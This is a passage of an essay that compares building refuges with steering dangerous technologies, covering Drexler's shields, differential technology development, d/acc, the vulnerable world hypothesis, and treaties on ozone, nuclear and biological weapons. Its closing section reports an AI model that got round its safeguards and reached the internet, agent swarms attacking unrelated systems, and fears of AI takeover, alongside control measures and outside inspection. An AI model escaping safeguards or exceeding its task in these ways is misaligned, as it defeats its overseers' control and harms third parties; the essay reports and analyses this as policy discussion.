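Evidence from other kinds of protection is mixed but mostly reassuring. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had responded to safer cars by driving less carefully, which cancelled the benefit. In 2003 Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that seat belts did save lives, with no clear sign that drivers took more risks. A closer parallel is the proposal to cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight, which critics feared would make people stop cutting emissions. Christine Merk and colleagues tested this in Germany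 in 2016 by letting people buy carbon offsets. Those who had just learned about the proposal paid more, perhaps because it made climate change seem more serious.

Shelters may have had a similar effect. In 1960 hundreds of New Yorkers gathered outside City Hall and refused to take cover during the annual civil defence drill, and the government dropped these drills after 1961. The United States also agreed to a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963, two years after its largest shelter campaign. One case proves little, but Americans clearly kept trying to reduce the danger.

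None of this evidence concerns a small group with great influence over a danger and a private way to escape it. Unlike an ordinary voter, the owner of an AI company or the head of a government might have a place on a rocket, and would then suffer less from a mistake. A better refuge would give such people a stronger incentive to take risks, and the average behaviour of drivers or German householders is weak evidence of how they would act.

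### Who gets a place

Americans argued about this in 1961 as well. A man in a Chicago suburb told *Time* that he would mount a machine gun at his shelter hatch to keep his neighbours out. L. C. McHugh, a Jesuit priest, wrote in the magazine *America* that a family could rightly use force against people trying to break into its shelter. Other clergymen were appalled. Meanwhile, the government was finishing a bunker for Congress beneath the Greenbrier hotel in West Virginia, and its existence stayed secret until 1992.

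Private refuges have become more elaborate since then. A developer in Kansas turned an old missile silo into flats costing a million dollars or more. In 2017 Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, guessed that more than half of Silicon Valley's billionaires had bought some kind of hideaway, and some leading AI developers have talked about their own. The writer Douglas Rushkoff describes a meeting at which rich men asked him how to keep control of their guards after a collapse made money worthless. Mars might be only slightly more open. In his 2017 paper Musk hoped to cut the price of moving there to about $200,000, roughly the price of an American house at the time but more than most people in the world could ever pay.

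Defenders of refuges can answer that a refuge doesn't have to be private. Switzerland's shelters are for everyone, and Finland's public shelters also serve as swimming pools and sports halls. But these protect people for months at most, and a refuge meant to last for decades would be far too expensive to build for so many people. Even at ten times the price of a submarine, Jebari's shelter would cost more than $130 million for each of its 150 occupants.

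A lottery, which Jebari proposes, is the fairest alternative. In a country of ten million people, with the whole crew changing once a year, each person would have about a 1 in 67,000 chance of being picked in any year. This would give individuals almost no protection, but a president would have the same chance as a cleaner, so nobody in charge could count on escaping. A lottery would therefore also reduce the moral hazard, provided the powerful could not buy someone else's place or build a better shelter for themselves.

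Random choice conflicts with the need for skills, since a refuge that selected no surgeon or electrician might not last. Its organisers could hold a separate lottery within each trade, so that surgeons competed only with surgeons. Surgeons would then have a much better chance than shop assistants, but they still could not buy a place. Jebari's preference for young adults would also leave out most children and grandparents, so a refuge with a rotating crew might have to separate families.

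## Steering technology instead of leaving it

Even a fair lottery would leave almost everyone outside the refuge, and their fate would depend on what people did with the technology. The argument for steering starts from them. It has three premises:

1. The technology's harmful effects reach everywhere.
2. Withdrawing from a technology does not stop others from developing it.
3. People can influence which technologies appear, in what order, and how much harm they do.

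Whether the harm reaches everywhere depends on the disaster. A quarantine kept influenza out of American Samoa in 1918, but no island could keep out the smoke from a nuclear war. Development clearly goes on without those who withdraw, since other countries kept improving their guns after Japan stopped. Most of the disagreement is about how much influence people have over technology. If they have none, they may be unable to escape the danger or control it, so the failure of escape doesn't prove that steering works.

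### Why Drexler rejected walls, distance and bans

The engineer Eric Drexler, in *Engines of Creation* (1986), made this argument about machines that nobody had yet built. He expected engineers to make assemblers, molecule-sized machines that put things together atom by atom. Some would be replicators, able to copy themselves, and a replicator that fed on ordinary matter might spread and consume the living world. He thought such a replicator would be much simpler to design than a defence against it, just as a bacterium is simpler than an immune system. He therefore expected a dangerous period when someone could build one before anyone could build the defence.

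Drexler called hiding behind a wall or running far away "brittle methods" for getting through this period. If a replicator breached the wall or crossed the distance even once, the result would be disaster. A wall might keep out small replicators, but no fixed wall would stop a large, organised enemy.

Drexler was just as doubtful about stopping the research. Individual scientists could refuse to do it, but others would carry on. Campaigners could persuade their own government to ban it, but only in countries where the public has some power, so even if they won in all of those, a more repressive state would take the lead. He thought there was at least a case for giving up nuclear weapons unilaterally, because they can't occupy a country and a disarmed population could still resist an invader. But he thought resistance would be hopeless against replicators or advanced AI.

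A worldwide ban seemed more promising to him but almost impossible to negotiate and enforce. Nuclear weapons need rare metals, which makes the technology easy to define. But biochemistry leads to nanotechnology in small steps, as computing does to AI, and each step brings medical, military or economic benefits, so negotiators would have no natural place to set the limit. Inspectors can find reactors and missiles, but replicators are microscopic and software is intangible. Suppressing the research by force would mean conquering nuclear-armed rivals. The conqueror would then have to give up the research too and monitor the whole world for ever.

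These are good reasons against a permanent ban, but Drexler still wanted "selective, intelligently targeted delay", and his own plan depended on it. He hoped the democracies would develop assemblers first. They could then share the benefits without sharing the danger, by distributing assemblers that made only certain products and could copy themselves only a fixed number of times. Researchers would experiment in sealed, thumb-sized laboratories that would burn their contents if anyone tried to open them. Other countries would then have less reason to develop assemblers themselves, and the democracies could slow them further by destroying their own records of building the first ones.

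Meanwhile the democracies would build "active shields", automatic defences that fight hostile replicators as white blood cells fight germs. Engineers would improve them by pitting attacking machines against defending ones inside the sealed laboratories. Drexler supposed that automated engineering might work a million times as fast as human engineers, so a one-year lead would allow a million years' worth of human design work. He expected defenders to win because they would have equally good machines, along with prepared positions and more resources. Living things have defended themselves against germs this way for a billion years.

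The comparison with immune systems is less reassuring than he suggests. When an immune system fails, one animal dies and the species usually survives, but a failed shield might leave no one alive. The million years would also cover only design work, and experiments on slow physical or biological processes would take as long as ever. The plan also needs a clear lead over rivals. An article from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, warns that roughly equal rivals with self-replicating arms factories would each feel pressure to start arming first.

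No one has built an assembler. According to a comment on *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, Drexler predicted in 1995 that complete assemblers would exist by 2026. Open Philanthropy, a funder, looked into the subject and found no consensus on whether they are feasible. But Drexler's reasoning about walls and bans applies to anything that copies itself, travels and is easy to hide, including pathogens and, as he recognized, AI.

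### A retreat to space that still needed shields

In August 1997, members of the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of future technology, debated whether shields or distance would protect people better. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher now known for his work on existential risk, had asked whether anyone had studied active shields. Sandberg (1997) replied that they were feasible but unlikely to be perfect. He wrote that immune systems do a fairly good job but use a lot of energy.

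A week later Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested escaping into space as a way round the problem. Grey goo, the list's name for runaway replicators, might follow people there but would not have a planet's worth of material to use. Sandberg answered that he believed in active shields but thought space "the only really proven form of defense against goo". Nobody had tested either defence against goo, so calling space "proven" was an overstatement.

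Sandberg and Yudkowsky disagreed about how good a shield would have to be. Sandberg wanted a sufficiently strong one, in lines that Bostrom (1997) quoted the next day. Yudkowsky insisted that it had to be invulnerable, at least to goo, and that the goo might carry nuclear weapons.

In *NANO*, a message of 28 August, Yudkowsky (1997) described a plan to evacuate Earth. Somebody, for example Drexler, would develop nanotechnology in secret and disable all nuclear weapons before announcing that he had it. He would then launch each city into space as a colony until nobody was left on Earth. The colonies would orbit the Sun, at least 10 million miles from any planet and 100,000 miles from each other. Finally, he would give the technology to everyone and step down. Without a planet to consume, hostile replicators could spread only as spores, which a fairly primitive immune defence might stop.

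Yudkowsky listed the drawbacks himself. One colony might be able to destroy a thousand others in a first strike. Someone would need dictatorial powers to evacuate the Earth. An unknown number of colonies would destroy themselves through foolish experiments, and it was unclear how one person could do all the work. The escape argument's third and fourth premises rule out two of these drawbacks, foolish experiments and war between colonies.

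This plan still requires steering. One person has to control the technology completely until everyone has left, which is more control than Drexler asked for, and the colonies still need shields afterwards. Distance only makes shielding easier. In a much later interview, *Anders Sandberg on war in space*, Sandberg still thought distance made people safer, because a missile would take months to reach Mars and its targets could move in the meantime. A replicator that could change course would be harder to dodge.

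### Getting the protection first

Drexler wanted shields to exist before other people had replicators. Differential technology development applies the same idea to technology in general. Bostrom named it and discusses it in *Superintelligence* (2014). In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) say that using it requires people to foresee what a technology will do and to be able to speed up or delay its arrival. They find that both are sometimes possible.

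Three kinds of technology are worth speeding up, and Sandberg's later chapter, *Differential Technology Development*, gives examples of each. Safety technology makes the dangerous thing itself safer, as coded locks do for American nuclear weapons. Defensive technology limits the damage without changing the dangerous thing, as seat belts do. A substitute does the same job with less risk, as solar power does when it replaces coal.

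Sandberg's clearest example is encryption. Quantum computers, which use quantum physics to do some calculations far faster than ordinary machines, will be able to break nearly all current encryption once they are powerful enough. Cryptographers are therefore designing encryption that should withstand them, and the American standards agency published its first versions in August 2024. The work is urgent even if the machines are far off, because a spy can copy encrypted files today and read them later. Suppose a hospital needs 10 years to replace its encryption and must keep each record private for 20 years. The last records it encrypts the old way must stay secret until 30 years from now. If a powerful quantum computer arrives in 20 years, the hospital should have started 10 years ago.

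Quantum computers are easier to guard against than most dangers because everyone knows what the threat is, and an organisation can protect itself without asking anyone else to stop building them.

Speeding up protection also has the advantage of needing fewer people to agree than holding back danger does. Suppose 50 well-meaning laboratories could each release a dangerous organism, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If they decide independently, there is a 92 per cent chance that at least one releases it. If 50 funders could each pay for a useful vaccine, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of seeing its value, the chance that at least one pays is also 92 per cent. Sandberg calls the first case a curse and the second a blessing.

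Solar power is some evidence that money can change the order in which technologies mature. The price of panels has fallen by about 20 per cent each time total shipments have doubled, so ten doublings cut it by nearly 90 per cent. People kept investing for decades while solar power was too expensive to compete. The Manhattan Project also sped up a technology, but Sandberg thinks it is a poor model because it required a noticeable share of a superpower's budget and an arms race as motivation.

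He also imagines a history in which people developed space rockets before nuclear weapons. They might then have had settlements on other planets by the time they could destroy Earth. In that sense, a refuge is a protective technology that people could choose to develop sooner. But the same rockets would already have been available to carry nuclear warheads when those were invented.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants people to speed up technologies that favour defenders, so long as these do not put a central authority in charge of everyone's safety. He calls this d/acc, short for "decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". He set out the idea in *My techno-optimism*, which Fortune (2023) describes as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen.

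Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, illustrates this approach with a pandemic in 2042. The day after scientists publish the virus's genetic sequence, people can update their pocket air testers to detect it. Instructions for a vaccine that any modern medical facility can make are due within weeks. At first, most people rely only on filtered air. Later, about 60 per cent of them wear a mask when a tester beeps and stay at home when they test positive, and the disease is gone within two months.

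Sixty per cent could be enough if filters and ventilation also slow the virus. Suppose each infected person would normally infect five others, and filters and ventilation reduce this to two. If 60 per cent of infected people then pass the virus to nobody, the average falls to 0.8 and the outbreak shrinks. Without filters and ventilation, the same 60 per cent would leave the average at two, and the outbreak would keep doubling. The filters work like those in a sealed shelter, but they protect everybody and only have to slow the disease.

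Critics concerned with AI safety raised an objection that Buterin took especially seriously. They told him that his approach would be fine if strong AI were fifty years away, but that it might be three years away, with superintelligence three years after that. That would not leave enough time to build all the defences, so somebody also had to slow down dangerous AI. His first answer is legal liability, including for the owners of equipment that an AI hacks and uses to do catastrophic harm, which would give them a reason to secure it.

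If that were not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years. In one design, industrial AI chips stop working unless three international bodies all sign an approval every week. Each approval covers every chip, so the bodies could not exempt an ally's chips. But any one of them could shut down most of the world's AI by refusing to sign, and that much central power is in tension with a philosophy of decentralisation.

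### Preparing before a capability spreads

Some dangerous capabilities will spread whatever their developers do. Bernardi and colleagues ask what the rest of society can change, and they divide adaptation into avoiding, defending against and remedying harmful uses. Their simplest example is a criminal who uses AI to write convincing emails to an arms manufacturer's staff, to steal its designs and sell them to a foreign government. The company can do all three without changing the AI. It can help avoid the attack by making its employees' names and addresses harder to find. It can defend itself by training staff and letting very few people open secret files. To remedy a theft, it can keep some false documents on its servers, so that a buyer cannot trust the stolen ones.

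Bernardi and colleagues apply the same method to a gradual loss of control, in which companies, governments and armies hand more and more decisions to AI because doing so seems more efficient. A government could ban automation in certain roles until people have reason to trust it, or require a human to approve decisions such as a nuclear launch. As a remedy, they suggest agencies that could remove a harmful AI from its role. This might work against a bad automated manager, but a superintelligence that had taken control would probably not let an agency remove it.

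They think adaptation will matter more as AI gets cheaper. The computing to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least an estimated $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of the price. If costs kept falling tenfold every two years, a capability that costs $100 million today would cost $100,000 in six years. A government that relied on supervision would then have to supervise a great many developers.

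In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, suggests using these years to prepare. She separates two aims that people often confuse. A government that wants to know what the most advanced AI can do has to watch only the few companies with enormous computing clusters. Keeping a certain ability, such as engineering smallpox, from terrorists gets harder every year because that ability keeps getting cheaper. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until anyone with a large enough plot of land was a suspect.

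She calls the time between a clear forecast of a dangerous capability and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. Governments could use it to screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and help power companies secure their systems. They can also lengthen it by forecasting earlier or delaying open releases. Suppose a capability would normally spread 18 months after anyone clearly foresaw it, and power companies need three years to prepare. Foreseeing it a year earlier and delaying its release by six months would give them the full three years.

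Toner does not promise that adaptation will work, since several dangers might arrive within a few years, or power companies might be very slow to change. She is much less hopeful about adapting to an AI that tries to take over, because people have no experience of machines more capable than themselves. Lawfare points out that government reviews focused on releases also fail to address risks from the AI that companies use internally. Outsiders can't start preparing for a capability they don't know exists.

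The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* makes the same case more strongly. It calls nonproliferation "brittle", the word Drexler used for walls and distance, because it depends on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience spreads the defences across society. But thousands of hospitals, water companies and local councils must then each maintain their own defences, and an attacker can target any that fail to.

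### Too early to know, too late to change

In 1980 David Collingridge, who studied technology policy, described a dilemma for people trying to steer technology. While a technology is new, they can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it has become part of the economy and is hard to change.

People have misjudged new technologies. When someone asked Hiram Maxim whether his machine gun would make war more terrible, he said it would make war impossible. In the 1960s, Soviet military censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that don't reflect radar because they saw no military value in it. American engineers translated it and used it for their stealth bomber.

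Sandberg thinks foresight is easier when the danger comes from a technology's defining feature, when the technology improves in small steps, or when it spreads slowly. For example, physicists could tell long before anyone built a nuclear bomb that it would be far more destructive than an ordinary bomb, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical reactions.

Governments and companies can also decide in advance how they will respond to what they learn. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes "if-then commitments", under which a developer that finds a particular dangerous capability in its AI must have specific protections in place or delay the system. *Radical Optionality* proposes that governments act now to improve their ability to regulate AI, without yet deciding what to regulate. Both ideas postpone the decision until people know more, but neither makes the decision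 easier to carry out. A company may be least willing to keep its promise when it has to delay its most valuable system.

Refuge builders face a milder form of the dilemma. They also have to start before they know what will happen, and they can choose the wrong design, since a good refuge from a pandemic may be a poor one from a nuclear winter. But they don't have to predict which invention will cause the disaster. A sealed shelter with food for decades would help against several kinds of disaster, including some that nobody has thought of.

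### Defences that can also attack

Many protective technologies are also useful to attackers. For example, AI that helps owners find and repair flaws in their software can also help thieves exploit those flaws. Sandberg mentions self-spreading vaccines for wild animals, which would protect them cheaply but would also release a new contagious virus. He prefers substitutes that do the same job without spreading.

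Drexler recognised this problem in missile defence, where almost any system able to shoot down attacking missiles could also stop a rival from launching anything into space. He suggested an automatic system that would fire only at a mass launch, whichever side it came from, and that no general could command from day to day. This would make abuse harder, but it might leave nobody able to stop the system if it made a mistake.

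Dual use is also a reason to prefer a shelter on Earth to a settlement in space, whose rockets could serve as weapons.

### Rivals who will not hold back

Buterin accepts that slowing technology down can work for a time, citing the success so far in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. But he thinks it can't work forever, because whoever cheats most will get ahead. *Radical Optionality* adds that strict rules may drive AI developers to countries with less oversight. These objections apply mainly to the half of differential technology development that delays dangerous technologies. A country that installs air filters protects its people whether or not its rivals do the same, and it loses nothing if they copy the design.

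In the discussion of *How powerful AIs get cheap*, a defender of nonproliferation argues that the United States and China are likely to cooperate on AI. The United States and the Soviet Union were further apart in ideology and trade, but they worked together to restrict nuclear weapons, whose spread threatened both. That precedent is weaker if Drexler was right about inspections, since neither government could easily check what software the other had.

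The clearest advantage of refuges over steering is that a country can build a shelter without anyone else's cooperation, and the shelter is still useful if every treaty fails. The exceptions are the large shelter programmes and space settlements that might alarm other governments.

### A discovery that ruins civilisation

The most troubling objection to steering is that it might require a police state. Bostrom's 2019 vulnerable world hypothesis holds that at some level of technology, civilisation will almost certainly be devastated unless people govern themselves very differently. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been good or mixed, but the urn may also hold a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

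Hanson's *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* quotes Bostrom's best-known illustration, a history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments might ban nuclear physics or try to remove all the glass and metal, and fighting might end only when nobody could find the parts for another bomb. In reality a bomb needs rare materials that are very expensive to refine, but nobody knew this until physicists worked it out.

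Bostrom thinks the world is exposed because states can't reliably police small groups, can't reliably cooperate with each other, and contain people with every kind of motive. If one person in ten million would use a device that could ruin civilisation, there would be about 800 such people worldwide. Police who stopped 99 per cent of them would still miss eight, and they would have to stop about 99.9 per cent to bring the expected number missed below one. His extreme remedy is therefore far stronger global government and far more preventive policing. In one version, everybody wears a device that constantly transmits sound and video for machines to interpret.

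A comment on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* points out that Bostrom is often misread as claiming that the world needs mass surveillance now. He considers the reason for it about as strong as the vulnerable world hypothesis is probable, and he discusses the drawbacks. He also recommends differential technology development, which could make a black ball less deadly before anyone draws it.

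Buterin objects that a central authority is often the source of the danger. An authority able to watch everyone could make a catastrophic mistake or never give up its power. His air testers and filters are meant to make such an authority unnecessary, but they would do so only for dangers that have a good defence. Air filters can't stop a nuclear bomb, for example, and decentralised defence would probably fail if anyone could make such a bomb from household materials.

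A refuge would be no use against many of the disasters Bostrom has in mind. *On the vulnerable world hypothesis* quotes his threshold, which is the death of 15 per cent of the world's population or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. A disaster that killed 15 per cent would leave nearly seven billion people alive, so humanity would not need a few hundred people in a refuge to restart it.

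A refuge that survived would at first be safer than the old world from a device that could kill everyone, because it would hold so few people. If one person in ten million would use the device, a shelter of 150 people would have about a 1 in 67,000 chance of containing one who would. But the refuge's purpose is to let humanity grow again. Once its descendants numbered ten million and had rediscovered the device, they could expect to have one such person among them, and they would need either a defence against the device or police to prevent its use.

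## What happened when societies tried to govern dangerous technologies

Governments have tried for decades to control dangerous technologies, with mixed results. The ozone layer is slowly recovering, but the Soviet Union broke a ban on germ weapons on a huge scale.

### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are stable gases that manufacturers once put in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that these gases would drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would split them and release chlorine. One chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules, because each round of reactions leaves it free to start again. Thinner ozone lets more ultraviolet light reach the ground, which causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops. In 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica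 was vanishing every spring.

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol two years later. At first it required rich countries only to halve their production of CFCs by the end of the century, but amendments soon required them to phase it out by 1996. Developing countries had until 2010, and a fund paid for by richer countries covered their extra costs. Members also stopped trading these chemicals with countries outside the treaty, so countries that refused to join lost suppliers and customers. Every country has now ratified it, which is rare for a treaty, according to *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, from the World Meteorological Organization (WMO).

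Recovery is slow because the gases stay in the air for decades. Down To Earth's *World Ozone Day* reports that, if current policies continue, scientists expect ozone to return to its 1980 level by 2040 over most of the world, by 2045 over the Arctic and by 2066 over Antarctica. The ozone holes of 2024 and 2025 were fairly small, but the hole varies so much from year to year that this proves little. The hole has also been forming later in the season, which the WMO considers a robust sign that recovery has begun. The best evidence of what the treaty prevented comes from a simulation that NASA's Paul Newman and colleagues published in 2009. In it, production of ozone-destroying chemicals kept growing by 3 per cent a year, and two-thirds of the world's ozone was gone by 2065.

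The CFC problem was unusually easy to solve. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. These companies could make money selling substitutes, and no army needed CFCs to win a war. Violations could also be detected in the atmosphere. In 2018, scientists who sample the air at remote stations reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Other researchers traced around half of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities moved against illegal producers, and emissions had fallen sharply by 2019.

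Some of the substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so governments agreed in 2016 to phase those down too. The WMO expects that agreement, which 164 parties have ratified, to avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

The world could withstand mistakes of this kind. Even the illegal factories, which released thousands of extra tonnes a year, delayed the recovery only slightly.

### Nuclear weapons

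In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and fifteen or twenty by 1975. Today there are nine. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and agree to let inspectors check their reactors. In return they get help with civilian nuclear power and a promise from the five recognised nuclear states to work towards disarmament. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. North Korea left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

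Kennedy's forecast is an imperfect guide to what would have happened without the treaty, since many countries might never have wanted a bomb. But some clearly did, including South Korea and Taiwan, which gave up secret programmes under American pressure, and South Africa, which dismantled six finished weapons. Bomb material is hard to make and fairly easy for inspectors to look for, and many countries felt safe enough under American or Soviet protection to do without their own bomb. Both superpowers also wanted to limit the number of countries with nuclear weapons.

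They were less successful at limiting their own arsenals. The number of warheads peaked at about 70,000 in 1986 and then fell by more than four-fifths, but the number in military stockpiles, which countries could use, has begun to rise again. It grew by roughly 130 during 2025, according to Kristensen and Korda (2026) in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook. The total still fell because countries dismantled old weapons faster than they added new ones. SIPRI breaks the figures down as follows.

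| Warheads worldwide | January 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed | 3,912 | 4,012 |
| In store for military use | 5,702 | 5,733 |
| Retired | 2,627 | 2,442 |
| Total | 12,241 | 12,187 |

The legal limits also ended on 5 February 2026, when New START, which held the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, expired without a successor. Russia had suspended its participation in 2023, and neither country had inspected the other's bases since 2020. SIPRI notes that neither country now publishes aggregate figures for its forces, so outsiders have to estimate them.

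None of these agreements removed the danger of war by mistake. On 9 November 1979, screens at the American air defence headquarters in Colorado showed a massive Soviet missile attack because someone had fed a training scenario into the live warning system. Fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, though the president was not on board. Officers then checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles, and called off the alert after about six minutes.

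The nuclear record therefore suggests that governments can steer a dangerous technology to a limited extent. They slowed the spread of nuclear weapons for sixty years, which von Neumann would not have expected, but they have relied partly on luck and good judgement in crises to avoid using them.

### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing, making or storing germ weapons. The United States had renounced its own in 1969, partly because its nuclear weapons made them seem unnecessary. The Soviet Union helped draft the convention, and soon afterwards began greatly expanding its secret germ weapons programme. At its height the programme employed perhaps 60,000 people, many of them at Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make civilian medicines. They worked on plague, anthrax and smallpox.

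In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments doubted this but could not disprove it. They learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak. Two years later the biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

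The convention had no inspectors to discover any of this, and it still has none. Diplomats spent years drafting a system of declarations and visits, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would miss cheats while exposing commercial and military secrets. The first objection has some merit, because a tank that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow anthrax, and neither product leaves traces in the air that can be detected from far away.

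Nearly 190 countries now belong to the Biological Weapons Convention, and none admits to having biological weapons. The ban probably discourages some governments from starting a program, since their scientists would have to hide the work from colleagues abroad and the government would risk disgrace. But the Soviet Union broke the ban for almost two decades without other governments learning how large its program was.

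### Mirror-image bacteria

Scientists have tried to prevent the danger from mirror-image bacteria before any exist. Many molecules of life come in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right gloves, and living things use almost entirely one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise many germs by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect it, and the viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check could not easily infect or digest it. If it found enough food it could use, it might spread through people, animals, plants and soil.

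In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning about mirror bacteria in *Science*, with a technical report of about 300 pages. They recommended that nobody create the bacteria, however good the laboratory's containment, and that funders refuse to pay for the work. According to *biological risk from the mirror world*, a summary from the time, most scientists who had thought about mirror life had assumed that it would hardly interact with ordinary life. Several who had been working towards it changed their minds and signed the warning. According to the summary, mirror bacteria were decades away at the pace of research then, though AI might speed it up.

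*Danger in the mirror*, in The Biologist, reports that the signatories do not believe any researchers are now trying to make mirror bacteria. Several American funders, including the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, have said they will not pay for such work. The news site ECOticias reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a worldwide moratorium. Scientists have met in Paris and Manchester to discuss which research should be allowed, because the tools for making mirror molecules have good uses. For example, mirror proteins last longer in the body than ordinary ones and might make better drugs.

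So far these are promises by people who mostly agreed with the warning. The Carnegie Endowment suggests starting with an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments, and regulating the key technologies later. Meanwhile, the United Nations' scientific advisory board found in March 2026 that the ability to make mirror life was growing, because laboratories had already built several of the parts, BBC Science Focus reports. The promises also require little sacrifice at present, since nobody knows how to finish a mirror cell and no company expects to profit from one soon. They will be harder to keep if mirror cells become easy to make.

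The case is still a counterexample to one part of Collingridge's dilemma, because scientists recognised a danger while almost nothing depended on the technology. Some of the people best able to build it stopped at their urging.

### The AI slowdown of 2026

AI developers have much more to lose by holding back. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, after an internal model got round its safeguards and reached the internet. The company says the pause came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

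The same month, Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, called for the whole industry to slow down. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gives two reasons. AI was helping to build the next generation of AI, which might soon improve faster than people could learn to control it. And in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet.

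He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. Now he believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that democratic governments and companies agree on limits to the speed of progress, and that the United States seek an understanding with China. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

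In November Anthropic went further and delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. The company also adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) notes that Amodei himself recommends 60 to 90 days. Dozens of engineers have moved from making models more capable to making them safer, and Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its systems. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), smaller-scale research continues and will make up for some of the delay.

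Nobody has yet measured whether any of this slows AI down. The best outside evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems and spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a likely range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Its study came out before Anthropic announced the delay, so it didn't measure the delay's effect. Even if the delay stopped all progress for six weeks, which it won't, a year at 1.9 times the earlier rate would still bring about 1.7 times as much progress as a year used to.

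METR's work is also a first test of inspection. METR needed Anthropic's permission to look, unlike the monitors who caught the CFC producers. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to check, but said the details would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He may be right, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's word.

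In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. The effect of a promise to act when a model crosses a threshold depends heavily on who decides whether the model has crossed it.

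The American government has so far left that decision with the companies. On 29 September President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models and keep them from hacking other systems, assign an internal team to check these controls, hire an outside evaluator, and have a board committee make sure problems get fixed. The accord is voluntary. It sets no common auditor or testing method, so two companies could both comply while applying very different standards.

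In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry police itself at all. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei now agrees that voluntary measures are not enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he asks for laws that require risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and limits on the speed of progress. He still thinks that stopping AI altogether is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build it first.

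OpenAI made its own proposal on the same day, 30 November. It wants limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, which society could relax as safety improves. It suggests setting them partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. An inspector could check this number, although nobody knows which value would be dangerous. OpenAI also says it is making safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, the difficulty Drexler expected with software.

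The European Union already has binding rules for developers of general-purpose AI. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from them, test their models and order them to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine them up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The rules mainly concern models that companies offer in Europe. It is less clear how far they apply to an unreleased model that an American company uses only for its own research, and unreleased models produced much of the acceleration that METR found.

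### What survival can prove

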